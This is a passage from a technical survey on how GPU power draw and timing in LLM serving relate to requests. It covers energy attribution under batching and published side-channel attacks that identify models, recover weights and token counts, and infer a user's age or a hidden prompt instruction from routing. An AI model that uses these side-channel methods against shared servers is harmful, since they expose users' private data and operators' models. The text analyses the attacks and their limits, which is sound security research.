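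Language can affect power through length, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to compare paired questions across languages, with measured energy and three fixed limits on reasoning tokens, but it has no results yet. The fixed limits should help separate the effect of language from that of length, although a model can still stop before reaching them.

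*Green Prompting* states in its introduction that correctness doesn't significantly influence energy use, but its results section describes correctness as outside the study's scope and reports no test of it.

Vellaisamy and colleagues recorded both energy and correctness for every response when they gave three models mathematics and science questions with different limits on reasoning. They published averages rather than a comparison of right and wrong answers of the same length. Comparing right and wrong answers without matching their lengths would be misleading, because hard problems tend to produce both longer responses and more mistakes. Across models, energy use did not predict accuracy. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on an H100, Qwen3-8B used 2,351 joules per mathematics problem and got 69% right, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B used 2,805 joules and got 13% right.

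Solovyeva and Castor accidentally came close to a direct test. After finishing the requested code, Deepseek-Coder-6.7B kept generating text until it reached the token limit, a behavior they call babbling. As a result, its responses to 164 programming problems with a 300-token limit were all the same length. It solved 61% of the problems, so the set includes many right and wrong answers.

Those responses used 1,567 joules on average, with a standard deviation of only 13 joules, or 0.8%. If right and wrong answers had differed in average energy by more than about 27 joules, that alone would have produced a larger spread, so correctness can't have changed the average by more than 1.7%. The true effect is probably much smaller, since the prompts also varied in length. Qwen3-4B, which also nearly always reached the limit, gives a similar bound of 1.5%. These bounds apply to two models writing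 code on one type of GPU, and they don't rule out a difference of a fraction of a percent.

There isn't even an accidental test of this kind for refusals or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Nobody has shown that power draw distinguishes either from an ordinary answer with the same number of tokens, and there is no strong theoretical reason to expect a difference in a dense model.

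A proper test would need about 1,000 responses of each kind. With a spread of 0.8%, that would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1% difference in average energy at the usual 5% significance level. At about 10 seconds per response on an A10, the test would take only about six hours of GPU time. Even if it found a difference that small, someone watching one response could use it to guess the kind correctly only about 52 or 53 times in 100.

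## Many requests on one GPU: measurements of shared servers

A commercial server rarely runs one request at a time. With continuous batching, dozens of requests can share each decode step, and the power sensor gives one reading for all of them. When traffic is light, that reading depends mostly on the number of active requests. On a busy server, adding or removing one request changes the reading by only a few watts.

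### Predicting power from the number of active requests

In *From Servers to Sites*, Wilkins and colleagues built a power simulator with just two inputs: the number of active requests at each moment and the change since the previous one. A rise in requests usually means the GPU is processing a new prompt. For each combination of model and hardware, they sorted measured power readings into 8 to 12 levels, from idle to full load. They trained a neural network to predict the level from the two inputs, and the simulator drew a power value at random from the range for that level.

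The measurements came from Microsoft Azure servers with eight A100s or eight H100s, running seven models on vLLM. The researchers read the power every 250 milliseconds. Requests arrived at random and independently of each other, at average rates from one every eight seconds to four per second. Each run lasted about ten minutes and was repeated five times.

For the five dense models, the median error in a run's total energy was between 0.6% and 4.5%, averaged over the hardware settings. The error for individual settings could be higher. A separate comparison using only Llama-3.1-70B on A100s gave 6.1%. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the error was about 11%. Wilkins and colleagues attribute this to expert routing, since the number of requests doesn't show which experts those requests use.

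Total energy is an easy test to pass because errors at different moments cancel. In the Llama-3.1-70B comparison, the simulator's typical error at a given moment was 27% of the range of measured power, only a little better than the 32% error of a baseline that always predicted the average power. The simulator was far better than the baseline at reproducing how power fluctuates. Part of its error comes from timing, because it estimates when each request finishes instead of reading it from a log.

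A log of real requests helps predict power draw. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic and used the logged request times to predict power for each second. The predictions had a median error of 2.8% and a median correlation of 0.83 with the measurements.

Both methods go from requests to power. Going the other way is harder, because many different sets of requests can produce the same reading.

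### When a single request stands out

The plot in which every major change in power matched a change in the request count came from one of the lowest arrival rates that Wilkins and colleagues tested, one request every four seconds. Even at that rate, many requests overlap. Suppose each takes 2.4 seconds, like the 500-token response on the example H100. With random arrivals, the chance that a request runs from start to finish without overlapping another is e^(−2λT), where λ is the arrival rate and T is the duration:

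| Arrivals | Requests that never overlap another |
|---|---|
| One every 8 seconds | 55% |
| One every 4 seconds | 30% |
| One per second | 0.8% |
| Four per second | 1 in 200 million |

At one request every four seconds, the GPU is running at most one request 88% of the time. The power trace therefore looks like a series of separate responses, although most responses overlap another at some point.

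Wang and colleagues measured how the power signal on H200s fades as randomly timed requests arrive more often. At up to one request every two seconds, power fell nearly to idle between requests. The 99th percentile of second-to-second changes in power was 410–490 watts at rates up to one request per second, but only 42–48 watts at four per second and above. The large steps that mark the start and end of a response had shrunk by about a factor of ten.

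The average rate matters less if requests come in bursts. When Wang and colleagues replayed a bursty stretch of recorded traffic to a 32-billion-parameter model on two H200s, the pair's power draw switched repeatedly between about 280 watts and 1,100 watts, even though arrivals averaged 1.6 per second. A steadier stretch kept both GPUs near their power limits for the whole run. Someone watching the bursty trace could tell when each burst happened but would struggle to count the requests in it.

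### Saturation

In their Blackwell experiments, Luo and colleagues sent conversation prompts to Qwen3.8-27B at increasing rates. The power figures are totals for the two GPUs that shared the model:

| Requests per second | GPU power | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 662 W | 401 |
| 2 | 756 W | 595 |
| 4 | 792 W | 1,158 |
| 8 | 800 W | 1,449 |
| 16 | 802 W | 1,494 |

When the arrival rate quadrupled from 4 to 16 requests per second, power rose by only 10 watts. The throughput column suggests that the server had run out of capacity. At 4 requests per second, it produced about 290 tokens per request. Producing as many per request at 16 requests per second would have required more than 4,600 tokens per second, three times what the server managed, so most of the extra requests were probably waiting in a queue, where they used almost no GPU power. The power limit doesn't explain the small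 increase, since each GPU could draw up to 600 watts.

The same two GPUs drew about 840 watts when they worked on one mathematics problem at a time, slightly more than when they served 16 requests per second. The comparison is rough because the prompts and response lengths differed, but a reading of 800 watts on this server could come from either heavy traffic or a single user.

This happens because decode is memory-bound and a whole batch shares the parameter reads that a single request already needs. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a server with eight H100s. Switching from normal benchmark traffic to one request at a time cut throughput by a factor of 11 but power by a factor of only 1.5.

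Wang and colleagues varied the maximum number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 256. For Qwen3-32B on one A100, which has a 400-watt limit, power rose only from about 350 to 400 watts. Across six models and three types of GPU, the average response time stayed at 5–6 seconds up to 32 requests, then rose to 21 seconds at 256. Once the GPU reaches its power limit, extra requests slow every response without raising the measured power.

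Their formula for average power makes it possible to estimate what each extra request adds. These are its predictions for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, with an average context of 512 tokens:

| Active requests | Predicted power | Added per extra request since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 W | – |
| 1 | 444 W | 318 W |
| 4 | 442 W | about 0 |
| 8 | 466 W | 6 W |
| 16 | 504 W | 5 W |
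| 32 | 550 W | 3 W |
| 64 | 594 W | 1.4 W |
| 128 | 627 W | 0.5 W |
| 256 | 647 W | 0.2 W |

(The small dip between one and four requests is probably an artefact of the curve they fitted.)

The first request accounts for more than half of the full power range. After that, the number of requests is hard to infer from the power. The formula's median error of 2.7% is about 15 watts at 32 requests, so a reading of 550 watts is consistent with about 25 to 40 requests. At 128 requests, the same percentage error gives a range of about 90 to 230. These ranges assume the observer already knows the model, the GPU and the typical context length.

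### One model on several GPUs

Large models often don't fit on one GPU. The usual solution for a single server is tensor parallelism, which splits every layer so that all the GPUs work on the same step at the same time. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B this way on one, two and four H100s, with 32 requests in progress:

| GPUs | Power per GPU | Total GPU power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 551 W | 0.55 kW |
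| 2 | 527 W | 1.05 kW |
| 4 | 439 W | 1.75 kW |

The single-GPU machine had a power cap of 575 watts instead of the normal 700, so its figure may be too low.

Splitting the model across GPUs lowers the power of each one, but their power still rises and falls together. In 19 such runs, the largest one-second changes in total power were typically 93% of what they would have been if every GPU had changed at exactly the same moment. A sensor on one of the four GPUs therefore shows roughly the same pattern as a sensor on all of them. But when Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, ran on two H200s, the dips in power appeared mainly on one of them.

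The dips occur because Wang and colleagues gave all 32 requests the same output length. The requests started and finished together, and power changed each time the next 32 replaced them, which was every 6.9 seconds on one H100 and every 2.8 seconds on four. In such a workload, the interval between dips is close to the time one response takes, so an observer who knew the generation speed could work out the output length without isolating any request. This could happen in practice with a large batch job that has a fixed output length. Ordinary chat traffic mixes short and long responses, which end at different times.

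### Why one request has no single energy cost

Suppose requests A and B each use 100 joules when they run alone, but only 120 joules in total when they run together. These totals don't determine how much of the 120 joules to attribute to A.

- Alone, A costs 100 joules. By that measure A and B together cost 200, which is 80 more than the GPU used.
- If B was going to run anyway, adding A costs 20 joules. The same is true of B, and the two added costs come to only 40 joules.
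- An equal split gives each request 60 joules, which adds up correctly.

All three figures are correct, but for different questions. The power trace gives no basis for choosing among them, because the shared parameter reads and the static power can't be attributed to either request alone.

Vellaisamy and colleagues divide a batch's energy equally among its requests, which seems fair only because every request in a batch has the same prompt and output length. They also found that the energy saved by batching depends heavily on the length of the prompt. With ten output tokens per request, running 16 requests together cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.31 when the context was 512 tokens, but only 1.17 when it was about 4,000. Requests in a batch can share the parameter reads, but each prompt needs its own arithmetic, and with long prompts the arithmetic dominates.

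Other researchers use averages. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) calculates a request's energy by multiplying the average energy per output token on a full server by the average number of output tokens. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) describes a system that looks up each request's energy on a curve measured in advance at different loads. Energy per token was about 30 times higher at the lightest load than at the heaviest, so the system's estimate for the same response could differ by that much between quiet and busy hours. Both methods are reasonable for estimating emissions, but neither measures how a particular request changed the power draw.

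### JouleShare: measuring a fair share

The Shapley value is a standard method from game theory for dividing a shared total, such as the energy used by a batch of requests. Each request's share is the energy it adds when it joins the batch, averaged over every order in which the requests could join one at a time. If request A uses 150 joules alone, request B uses 50, and together they use 160, then A adds 150 if it joins first and 110 if it joins second, so its share is 130. B adds 50 or 10, so its share is 30. The shares add up to 160, and the larger request gets the larger share. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2024) explored the same rule for dividing a data centre's carbon emissions among its users.

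Calculating Shapley values requires knowing how much energy every possible subset of the requests would have used. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, measured this directly with a system they call JouleShare. They ran all 255 subsets of each group of eight requests through vLLM, reading the GPU's power every 100 milliseconds and subtracting idle power. The 40,800 runs covered 80 groups and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each subset twice, once with all its requests starting together and once with requests arriving half a second apart, as they might under continuous batching.

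Eight requests used 1,989 joules on average when they started together, compared with 8,532 joules when they ran one by one. With staggered arrivals, the figures were 2,545 and 8,286 joules. Batching therefore cut energy use by at least two-thirds, and the rule for dividing the remaining energy among the requests matters a great deal.

The most obvious rule is to charge each request in proportion to its tokens, counting prompt and output alike. One group shows how badly this can go wrong. Here are three of its eight requests:

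| Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Charge by token count | Shapley value, starting together | Shapley value, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,254 | 377 | 2,528 J | 975 J | 980 J |
| 39 | 376 | 122 J | 533 J | 543 J |
| 36 | 38 | 22 J | 30 J | 146 J |

Luo and colleagues picked this group because it had the largest error for a single request in the runs where requests started together. The first two requests produced almost the same number of output tokens, but the token rule gave one a share 21 times as large as the other's. The GPU processes prompt tokens in parallel, so each one takes little energy, and the two requests' Shapley values differ by less than a factor of two. The third request's prompt and output length stayed the same when the arrivals were staggered, but its share rose almost fivefold, so a fair share depends on the whole schedule and not only on the request.

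Nobody can rerun 255 subsets for every batch on a live server. Luo and colleagues therefore fitted a simple linear model, JCalib, to predict each request's share from its prompt and output token counts and from how those compare with the rest of the group. They also tested a rule that divides the energy in proportion to what each request uses alone, which an operator could apply only by running every request a second time. The error below is the percentage of a batch's energy that each rule assigned to the wrong requests, by comparison with the Shapley values:

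| Rule | 8 requests, together | 8 requests, staggered | 16 requests, together | 16 requests, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 22% | 23% | 24% | 26% |
| Stand-alone energy | 8% | 10% | 11% | 16% |
| JCalib | 6% | 9% | 10% | 14% |

For groups of 16, a full measurement would need 65,535 runs, so the researchers estimated the Shapley values from a sample of orders. Sampling noise could account for up to about 4 percentage points of those errors. They also used an H100 GPU instead of an A800, without refitting JCalib.

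The token rule did much better on ordinary chat. When requests started together, it misallocated about 5% of the energy for three of the four models and 8% for the fourth. Chat requests resemble each other, so most sensible rules divide the energy similarly. Their results differ more when long documents and short questions share a batch.

JouleShare has been tested only on replayed groups of requests, not live traffic, and it covers only the GPU, not the rest of the server. A 16-request batch is also small for a commercial service. More importantly for interpreting power traces, JCalib gets its information about individual requests from the log, and the power sensor supplies only the total to divide. An operator can use the resulting shares to bill customers or find requests that use a lot of energy, but not as independent evidence of a request's length, because the length was used to calculate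 them.

The experiment also showed that running a batch with and without one request may not isolate that request, because removing it can change how long the others run. Even though the model always chose its most likely next token, which should make its output repeatable, a request produced the same number of tokens across different batches only 33% of the time. Batching slightly changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. When the lengths differed, they varied by a median of 36 tokens.

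### What the log recovers

An operator of a busy server can log how many requests are active at each moment and which prompts the GPU is processing. If the log and the power readings share a clock, the operator can predict total power within a few percent and assign each request a share of the energy under a stated rule, but can't use this data to reconstruct the power trace that a request would have produced alone.

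The operator can still check the request log against measured power, but less precisely than with one request at a time. An unlogged request would add more than 300 watts on an otherwise idle H100, but only two or three watts alongside 32 others, well within the formula's 15-watt error. On a saturated GPU, the operator would do better to look for unexplained slowness. A stall that affects the whole batch should still appear as a dip in power, and the operator could use the log to see which requests were active, but not which one caused the stall.

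The average effect of a request's length on energy use is easier to estimate than the energy used by a single request. Each request shares the GPU with a different mix of others, so a regression over thousands of logged requests could estimate how much energy a longer prompt or response adds on average. If the operator also kept the text, a regression could test whether topic affects energy use at a given length.

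### What an outside observer loses

Without the log, an observer of a busy server mainly loses track of when each response begins and ends. Power falls by about 300 watts when a response ends on a GPU running nothing else, but by only about 2 watts when 31 other requests are still running, and a new request may take the finished one's place at the next step. The observer can still tell an idle server from a busy one and see large bursts of traffic. Very long prompts may also stand out if the GPU is running below its power limit. To link any of these to a particular user, the observer would need other information, such as when that user pressed send.

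Batching therefore gives some protection even when the operator hasn't planned it, and the published attacks tend to avoid it. Fu and colleagues kept other jobs off the GPU while their observer recorded its power. They did this by removing the unused partition and filling spare memory in the victim's partition. *PAGE404* (2026), which describes a timing attack rather than a power attack, estimates output length on the assumption that the server handles one request at a time.

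An observer who rents one partition of a GPU can't always work out the other partitions' power by subtracting their own program's power from the whole-device reading. The power of programs running together doesn't always add up. In *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025) ran two programs at once on the same GPU, one using 32-bit arithmetic and the other 64-bit. The pair drew much less power than the sum of the predictions for each. The discrepancy was smaller when both programs used the same kind of arithmetic, as two language models might.

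An operator can estimate each partition's power from activity counters, which NVIDIA reports separately for each partition. Vamja and colleagues did this, then scaled the estimates to match the measured total. An outside observer without the other partitions' counters has only the total power.

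## What outside observers have recovered from power: attack experiments

Outside observers have used a GPU's power readings to identify the model it was running and to estimate the age of someone whose text the model had processed earlier. They have also used magnetic sensors and antennas to recover the layout of neural networks and some of their weights. None of these GPU experiments recovered the words of a response.

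### Identifying the model

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested eight published language models one at a time on an NVIDIA A40, recording the GPU's power and temperature while each model ran continuously for two minutes. They made 100 recordings of each model. They trained a neural network on 80% of the recordings and tested whether it could identify the model's family from the rest. They repeated this five times, holding back different recordings each time.

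For the eight language models, the network identified the right family in 95.00% of the test recordings in the best of the five rounds, and 89% on average. Four of the eight belong to one family, T5, so always guessing T5 would have scored 50%. For eight vision models, which classify images, the best result was 91.25% and the average was 84.75%.

Larger models drew more power and warmed the GPU faster, and seven readings a second over two minutes are enough to detect this. The observer doesn't need to pick out individual tokens or even individual requests.

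A second network then inferred design details, such as the number of layers, with 100% accuracy. For Meta's family, this meant choosing between two models that the network had already seen in training, one twice as deep as the other. The network would still assign one of the known labels to a model from outside the training set.

Chaudhuri and colleagues let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, which made the temperature curves easy to compare, but a GPU in constant use would already be warm. They also tested the attack with other programs running in the background. When a matrix multiplication ran alongside the language model, accuracy at identifying the model's family still averaged 89.25%. They present this as a stand-in for a GPU split with MIG, but the A40 doesn't support MIG, so the programs must have shared an undivided GPU. The background work was also continuous. Wilkins and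 colleagues found that power on a real server jumps whenever a request arrives or finishes. Those jumps would be harder to ignore than a steady load.

### Layers and weights: magnetic and radio measurements

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that an external probe can take millions of readings per second. Readings this frequent can show what happens inside a single pass through a network.

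In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and sampled it 47,000 times a second. They mostly studied image-recognition networks. Each type of layer produced a recognisable pattern in the signal, which dropped sharply between steps because the GPU finishes one step before it starts the next. Their classifier labelled 96.8% of the samples from an NVIDIA Titan V with the right type of step. It recovered the whole sequence of steps without error for 40 of 64 test networks.

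Maia and colleagues noticed that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input, but not on the particular numbers. This helped them, because any input would reveal the network's design. It also means their sensor couldn't have distinguished two inputs of the same size.

Recovering a model's weights requires a signal that depends on the numbers the GPU processes. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) looked for one with a method borrowed from attacks on encryption. The attacker feeds the network known inputs and lists possible values for one weight. The attacker then predicts how many bits would flip inside the GPU on each input for each possible value, and checks which value's predictions best match the measured signal.

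They first held a probe over the bare chip of an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, and sampled the probe's signal 20 billion times a second. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. This usually took 100,000 or more recordings, though combining measurements from several moments when the GPU used the same weight could reduce the number to about 10,000. They chose inputs that were mostly zeros, so that only one weight at a time affected the result.

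The second target was much closer to a real language model service. Horvath and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B on an RTX 4090 gaming card and used an antenna to pick up the card's radio emissions from up to a metre away, through glass. Each generated token produced a separate burst, so they could count the tokens in outputs of one to five tokens. The first token took the longest, as expected if its time includes prefill.

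Weights were much harder to recover at that distance. The researchers assumed the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight, which left 5,106 candidates for the last one. In three such tests, using 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. The model has about a billion weights, and Horvath and colleagues say the long-range attack isn't yet practical.

They also compared recordings of one fixed input with recordings of random inputs and found a clear statistical difference, so the values in a prompt affect the emissions of a GPU running a language model. But the test used 50,000 recordings, with 32 copies of the same input in each batch, and only established that a difference existed. An attacker can average over thousands of requests to find a weight, because the weight is the same in all of them, but someone's private answer may appear only once.

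### How a recurrent state stores a conversation

The age experiment by Fu and colleagues concerns text that a model has already processed and kept in a recurrent state. An ordinary attention layer adds a new key and value to the KV cache for every token, while a recurrent layer mixes each new token into a single fixed-size block of numbers. Qwen3.5-2B, one of the models in the study, has 18 recurrent layers and six attention layers. Its recurrent state contains about 4.7 million numbers, however long the conversation is.

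In that model, each part of the state is a table S of 128 × 128 numbers, and a new token updates it as follows:

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, as in attention, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged under multiplication. The decay α scales down everything already in the table. The gate β controls how strongly the layer removes what it had stored under a similar key and writes the new value in its place. The layer reads the table by multiplying it by a query q, giving qᵀS′.

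No entry in the table corresponds to a particular word. If a service removes a sentence from the visible prompt, the sentence's contribution to S remains until later updates fade or overwrite it. How long that takes depends on the model and the text.

Fu and colleagues first tested this in software, with direct access to the state. They used comments by 300 synthetic authors of known age. They predicted an author's age from 0.17% of the numbers in the state with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median. In another test, they gave the model one of four private facts, followed by 24 turns of public conversation. They could still identify the fact for 42% of people, compared with 21% in a control without the fact.

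The stored information also affected what the model did next. When the researchers replaced one person's recurrent state with another's and left the attention cache unchanged, the model's later preferences shifted towards the second person's instructions in all 384 tests.

### From private history to a drop in power

Fu and colleagues used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny to test whether any of this affected the power sensor's readings. The model has both recurrent layers and 40 expert layers, and each token uses six experts per expert layer.

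The experiment ran 16 sessions in one batch, all processing the same eight tokens of public text. Fifteen were copies of an anchor, a session whose history the observer knew. The sixteenth was the target, whose history was private. The anchor copies always used the same experts because their histories were identical. The target processed the same text, but its stored history changed its internal numbers, so it used some different experts.

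Suppose the anchors use experts 1 to 6 in some layer, and the target uses experts 1 to 4, 9 and 12. The GPU then has to run eight experts instead of six. The software ran each expert as a separate piece of work, so eight took longer than six. A batch of only anchors needed 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 pieces. In a check with 32 targets, replacing one anchor with a target added 209 to 465 pieces, or 11–24%.

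The extra time for any one token was small, so the researchers ran the eight tokens on 32 copies of the sessions, which raised the average delay to 1.09 seconds. If the copies ran one after another, the delay was about 4 milliseconds for each of the 256 steps, too short for the power sensor to detect in a single step.

The observer read whole-device power every 20 milliseconds and looked for the drop from active to idle. A program tried every dividing point in a recording and chose the one that left the readings on each side closest to that side's average. It then subtracted the time of the drop in the all-anchor run. The A100's sensor produces a new value only about every 100 milliseconds, so most of the readings must have been repeats, but a one-second delay still covers about ten new values.

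The method used only the time at which power dropped, not how much power the GPU drew while working. The experiment is therefore evidence that private text can change how long a GPU works and that power readings can reveal the difference, but not that processing different words draws different amounts of power.

Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure with four anchors, which gave four delays for each author. They used 24 authors to calibrate how delays corresponded to differences in routing. A formula fitted to authors whose ages were known then estimated each author's age from the four routing differences. They tested it on 60 authors not used for fitting or calibration.

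### How accurate the age estimates were

The experiment had two versions. In the isolated version, only the recurrent state came from the target's private text, while the attention cache came from public text shared by everyone, so any information about age must have come through the recurrent state. In the service version, each session kept everything it would normally keep, and a single unprivileged account both submitted the public requests and read the power draw. The account received no text back.

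| Method | Average error, isolated | Average error, service |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the median age | 11.33 years | 11.33 years |
| Exact routing, from software | 7.56 years | 8.32 years |
| Routing inferred from power | 7.78 years | 9.64 years |
| Control recordings with only anchors | 11.35 years | 11.02 years |

In the isolated version, the power sensor added only about 0.2 years of error. Most of the error arose because the routing predicted age only roughly. The controls did no better than guessing the median, as expected if the signal came from the target.

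The service version is weaker. It improved on the baseline by 1.69 years, compared with 3.56 in the isolated version, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. It also used the same 60 authors, so it doesn't show that the result holds for new people. With an average error of nearly ten years, the estimates may help target advertising slightly better, but they would be of very little use to a stalker.

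The authors were synthetic, too. Real people might reveal more or less about their age in what they write.

### What the observer needed

Measuring one person took 320 seconds, because each of the four anchors needed a target run and an all-anchor run, at 40 seconds per run. Calibration on 24 other authors took more than two hours at the same rate and had to happen in the same session. The observer also had to know the model and have examples with known ages.

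More importantly, the observer controlled what the target shared a batch with. Fifteen identical anchors leave most experts unused, so the target's choices stand out. In the earlier example of 16 unrelated requests choosing 8 of 128 experts at random, the first 15 would use about 79 experts in a layer and the sixteenth would add only about three, and the total would depend as much on 15 strangers' texts as on the target's.

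Each repeat used a copy of the stored session, so all of them began from the same state. An ordinary chat service would continue the conversation instead, so each public request would change the state the observer was trying to measure. An attacker might get around this if the service let users branch a conversation, but not if it appended every message.

Other jobs on the GPU would also be a problem. The private history moved the drop in power by about a second, and another customer's request that finished a second late could move it just as far, or hide it by keeping the GPU busy. Fu and colleagues avoided this in the isolated version by keeping other jobs off the GPU.

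Access to the sensor was the more realistic part. An account on the host machine recorded the age data, but in a separate test, a process inside a container with only a small MIG partition could also read the power draw of the whole A100.

### The same steps with different values: a circuit board

The GPU experiment can't show whether the stored numbers themselves affect power, because different histories led to different amounts of work. Fu and colleagues tested this effect separately on a CW305, a circuit board with a reprogrammable chip that researchers use for side-channel experiments. They programmed the chip to do part of the calculation that reads a recurrent state. The chip performed the same multiplications in the same order for every person, so the schedule carried no information about the person.

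The histories belonged to 128 synthetic people whom the attack had not seen before, in two separate groups of 64. Each person had two private facts, a condition and a "vault word", and each fact had four possible values. In the first group, the chip multiplied each person's state by coefficients from that person's own session, which could leak information too. In the second, everyone had the same coefficients. The controls replaced the private state with public data:

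| Facts recovered, out of 64 people | Own coefficients | Control | Same coefficients | Control | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 51 | 11 | 51 | 18 | 16 |
| Vault word | 49 | 25 | 42 | 15 | 16 |
| Both | 40 | 5 | 34 | 5 | 4 |

The second group was necessary because the control for the vault word still recovered 25 words with each person's own coefficients, which suggests that the coefficients leaked some information. With the same coefficients for everyone, the control fell to about the level of guessing, but the recordings with private state still yielded 42 words, so the stored values were enough to reveal the facts.

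These figures come from comparing each person's recordings with control recordings, which a real attacker might not have. Without that comparison, the attack recovered both facts for 36 people in the first group and 33 in the second, so the control recordings helped only a little.

The signal was easy to measure on this board because its chip ran at 10 MHz and used a single multiplier. An A100 runs more than a hundred times faster and does thousands of multiplications at once. The observer sampled the power 40 million times a second and averaged many repeats. In the first group, the test took about 25,600 recordings and 83 seconds per person, including controls. The experiment confirms, with values from a real model, the bit-flip effect that the bench tests found with artificial matrices. On a GPU, the same effect would be mixed with the chip's other activity, and NVML would average it over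 millions of clock cycles.

### What else routing could reveal

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) argues that a complete record of the experts chosen for each token reveals almost as much as the text itself, but it deliberately leaves out how an attacker could get that record from physical measurements. The power drop in the Granite experiment contained far less information. It gave one total for 40 layers and eight tokens and did not show which experts had run.

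Experiments that did identify individual experts had other advantages. *MoEcho* (2025) timed how quickly a computer could reload each expert from memory, since a recently used expert loads faster. *GATEBLEED* (2025) inferred with 100% accuracy which of two experts an Intel processor had used, but one expert had more layers than the other. The experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are all the same size, so a simple difference in workload wouldn't distinguish them.

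In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction hidden earlier in a prompt leaves a pattern in the routing. They recorded which experts gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used while reading a software tool's output. In some runs, the hidden prompt told the model to ask for confirmation before a risky action. In others, it contained filler of the same length. The model worked on the same kind of coding task in both cases.

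They condensed each recording into 144 counts of how many experts had run, four for each of the model's 36 layers, and replayed these as bursts of activity on a CW305 board. They identified the instruction from the board's power 77% of the time with one request and 87.5% of the time when they averaged five, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 51–53% when they spread the same total activity evenly over time, so the information was in the pattern across layers, and a sensor that measured only total energy would have missed it.

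The experiment replayed every layer's activity, stretching each into a burst that the observer could measure. In the 8-billion-parameter example on an H100, a layer takes about 0.15 milliseconds, so a single NVML reading would cover hundreds of layers. The result shows that the routing contained the information, but not that a GPU's own power sensor could detect it. Fu, Shao and colleagues attacked a running model on a GPU, but they measured its timing rather than its power.

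They also used power to send a message between two MIG partitions. One program encoded the routing counts as half-second periods of heavy arithmetic and rest. An observer in the other partition read whole-device power and recovered all 25,920 bits correctly, so the partitions don't block power signals. But the sending program was designed to be readable and sent only two bits per second, whereas a language model's routing isn't slowed down to make it readable.

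The serving software also matters. The Granite experiment used software that runs each expert separately, so every additional expert added a piece of work. Faster serving programs often combine the experts into a fixed sequence of operations. When Fu, Shao and colleagues examined one such version of vLLM, all 360 decode steps launched the same pattern of 216 GPU operations. A fixed sequence removes the most obvious cause of the delay, but some delay may remain because a batch that needs more experts still has to read more data from memory. Nobody seems to have repeated the age experiment on such software.

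### How close this comes to the words of a response

The age experiment targeted stored text, and its observer learned nothing about the model's answers. The closest evidence about the words of a response is still the work of Alhalawani and colleagues, who used a probe under the processor of a Raspberry Pi.

They reached 97.2% accuracy on 50 keywords after a lot of preparation. They collected 2,415 recordings of each word, and every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, so the keyword was always the second token of the same short reply. They also fixed the processor's clock speed and used a hardware signal to mark the right part of each recording, although they argue that an attacker could find that part by matching patterns. With 250 recordings per word for training, accuracy was still 89%.

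A second method could choose from the model's whole vocabulary instead of 50 words. It estimated the 2,048 numbers from which the model calculates its scores for every token, then calculated the scores itself. For words it had trained on, the top-ranked token was correct 94.3% of the time. A version tuned for new words, tested on 25 words it had never seen, ranked the correct token among the top 100 in 67% of cases and essentially never in the top five. The median rank was 54. That could reveal a general topic, but it wouldn't produce a readable transcript.

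The same 2,048 numbers also depend on the prompt, so the researchers trained another model to reconstruct it. The reconstruction contained the right keyword in 88.7% of tests. The test prompts were all requests to repeat a short phrase and differed mainly in the keyword, so this result does not show that the model can reconstruct users' questions in general. A long, unpredictable prompt would be a much harder test.

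*TranScope* (2026) reports that the power an Intel CPU drew during each run carried a signal about whether the input had been in the model's training data. Knowing this doesn't reveal what the model is currently writing.

Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that moving the keyword attack to a data-centre GPU would be difficult because GPUs run faster and do more in parallel. The final matrix multiplication, which took 22.5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, would take about 0.16 milliseconds on an H100 with 16-bit weights. An observer with a close probe might still get tens of thousands of samples in that time, but one using NVML would get at most a single reading, which would also cover many other operations.

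## Recovering length and content from timing: attack experiments

The age experiment used the power sensor only to detect when the GPU stopped working. Other researchers have timed language models without measuring power, using network delays or slowdowns in their own programs. Their results indicate what an observer could learn from power readings that show only how long a response took.

### Why length can reveal a language or a label

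The time a service takes to respond reveals private information when the length of its output depends on that information. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) exploited this in translation and text classification services.

Translations differ in length partly because of the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary comes from its training text, so common words in well-represented languages become single tokens, while words in other languages are split into several. In Tower, a translation model that kept the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, Korean needs about twice as many tokens as other languages. If a French translation took 100 tokens, or 0.48 seconds on the H100 in the earlier example, the Korean one would take nearly a second.

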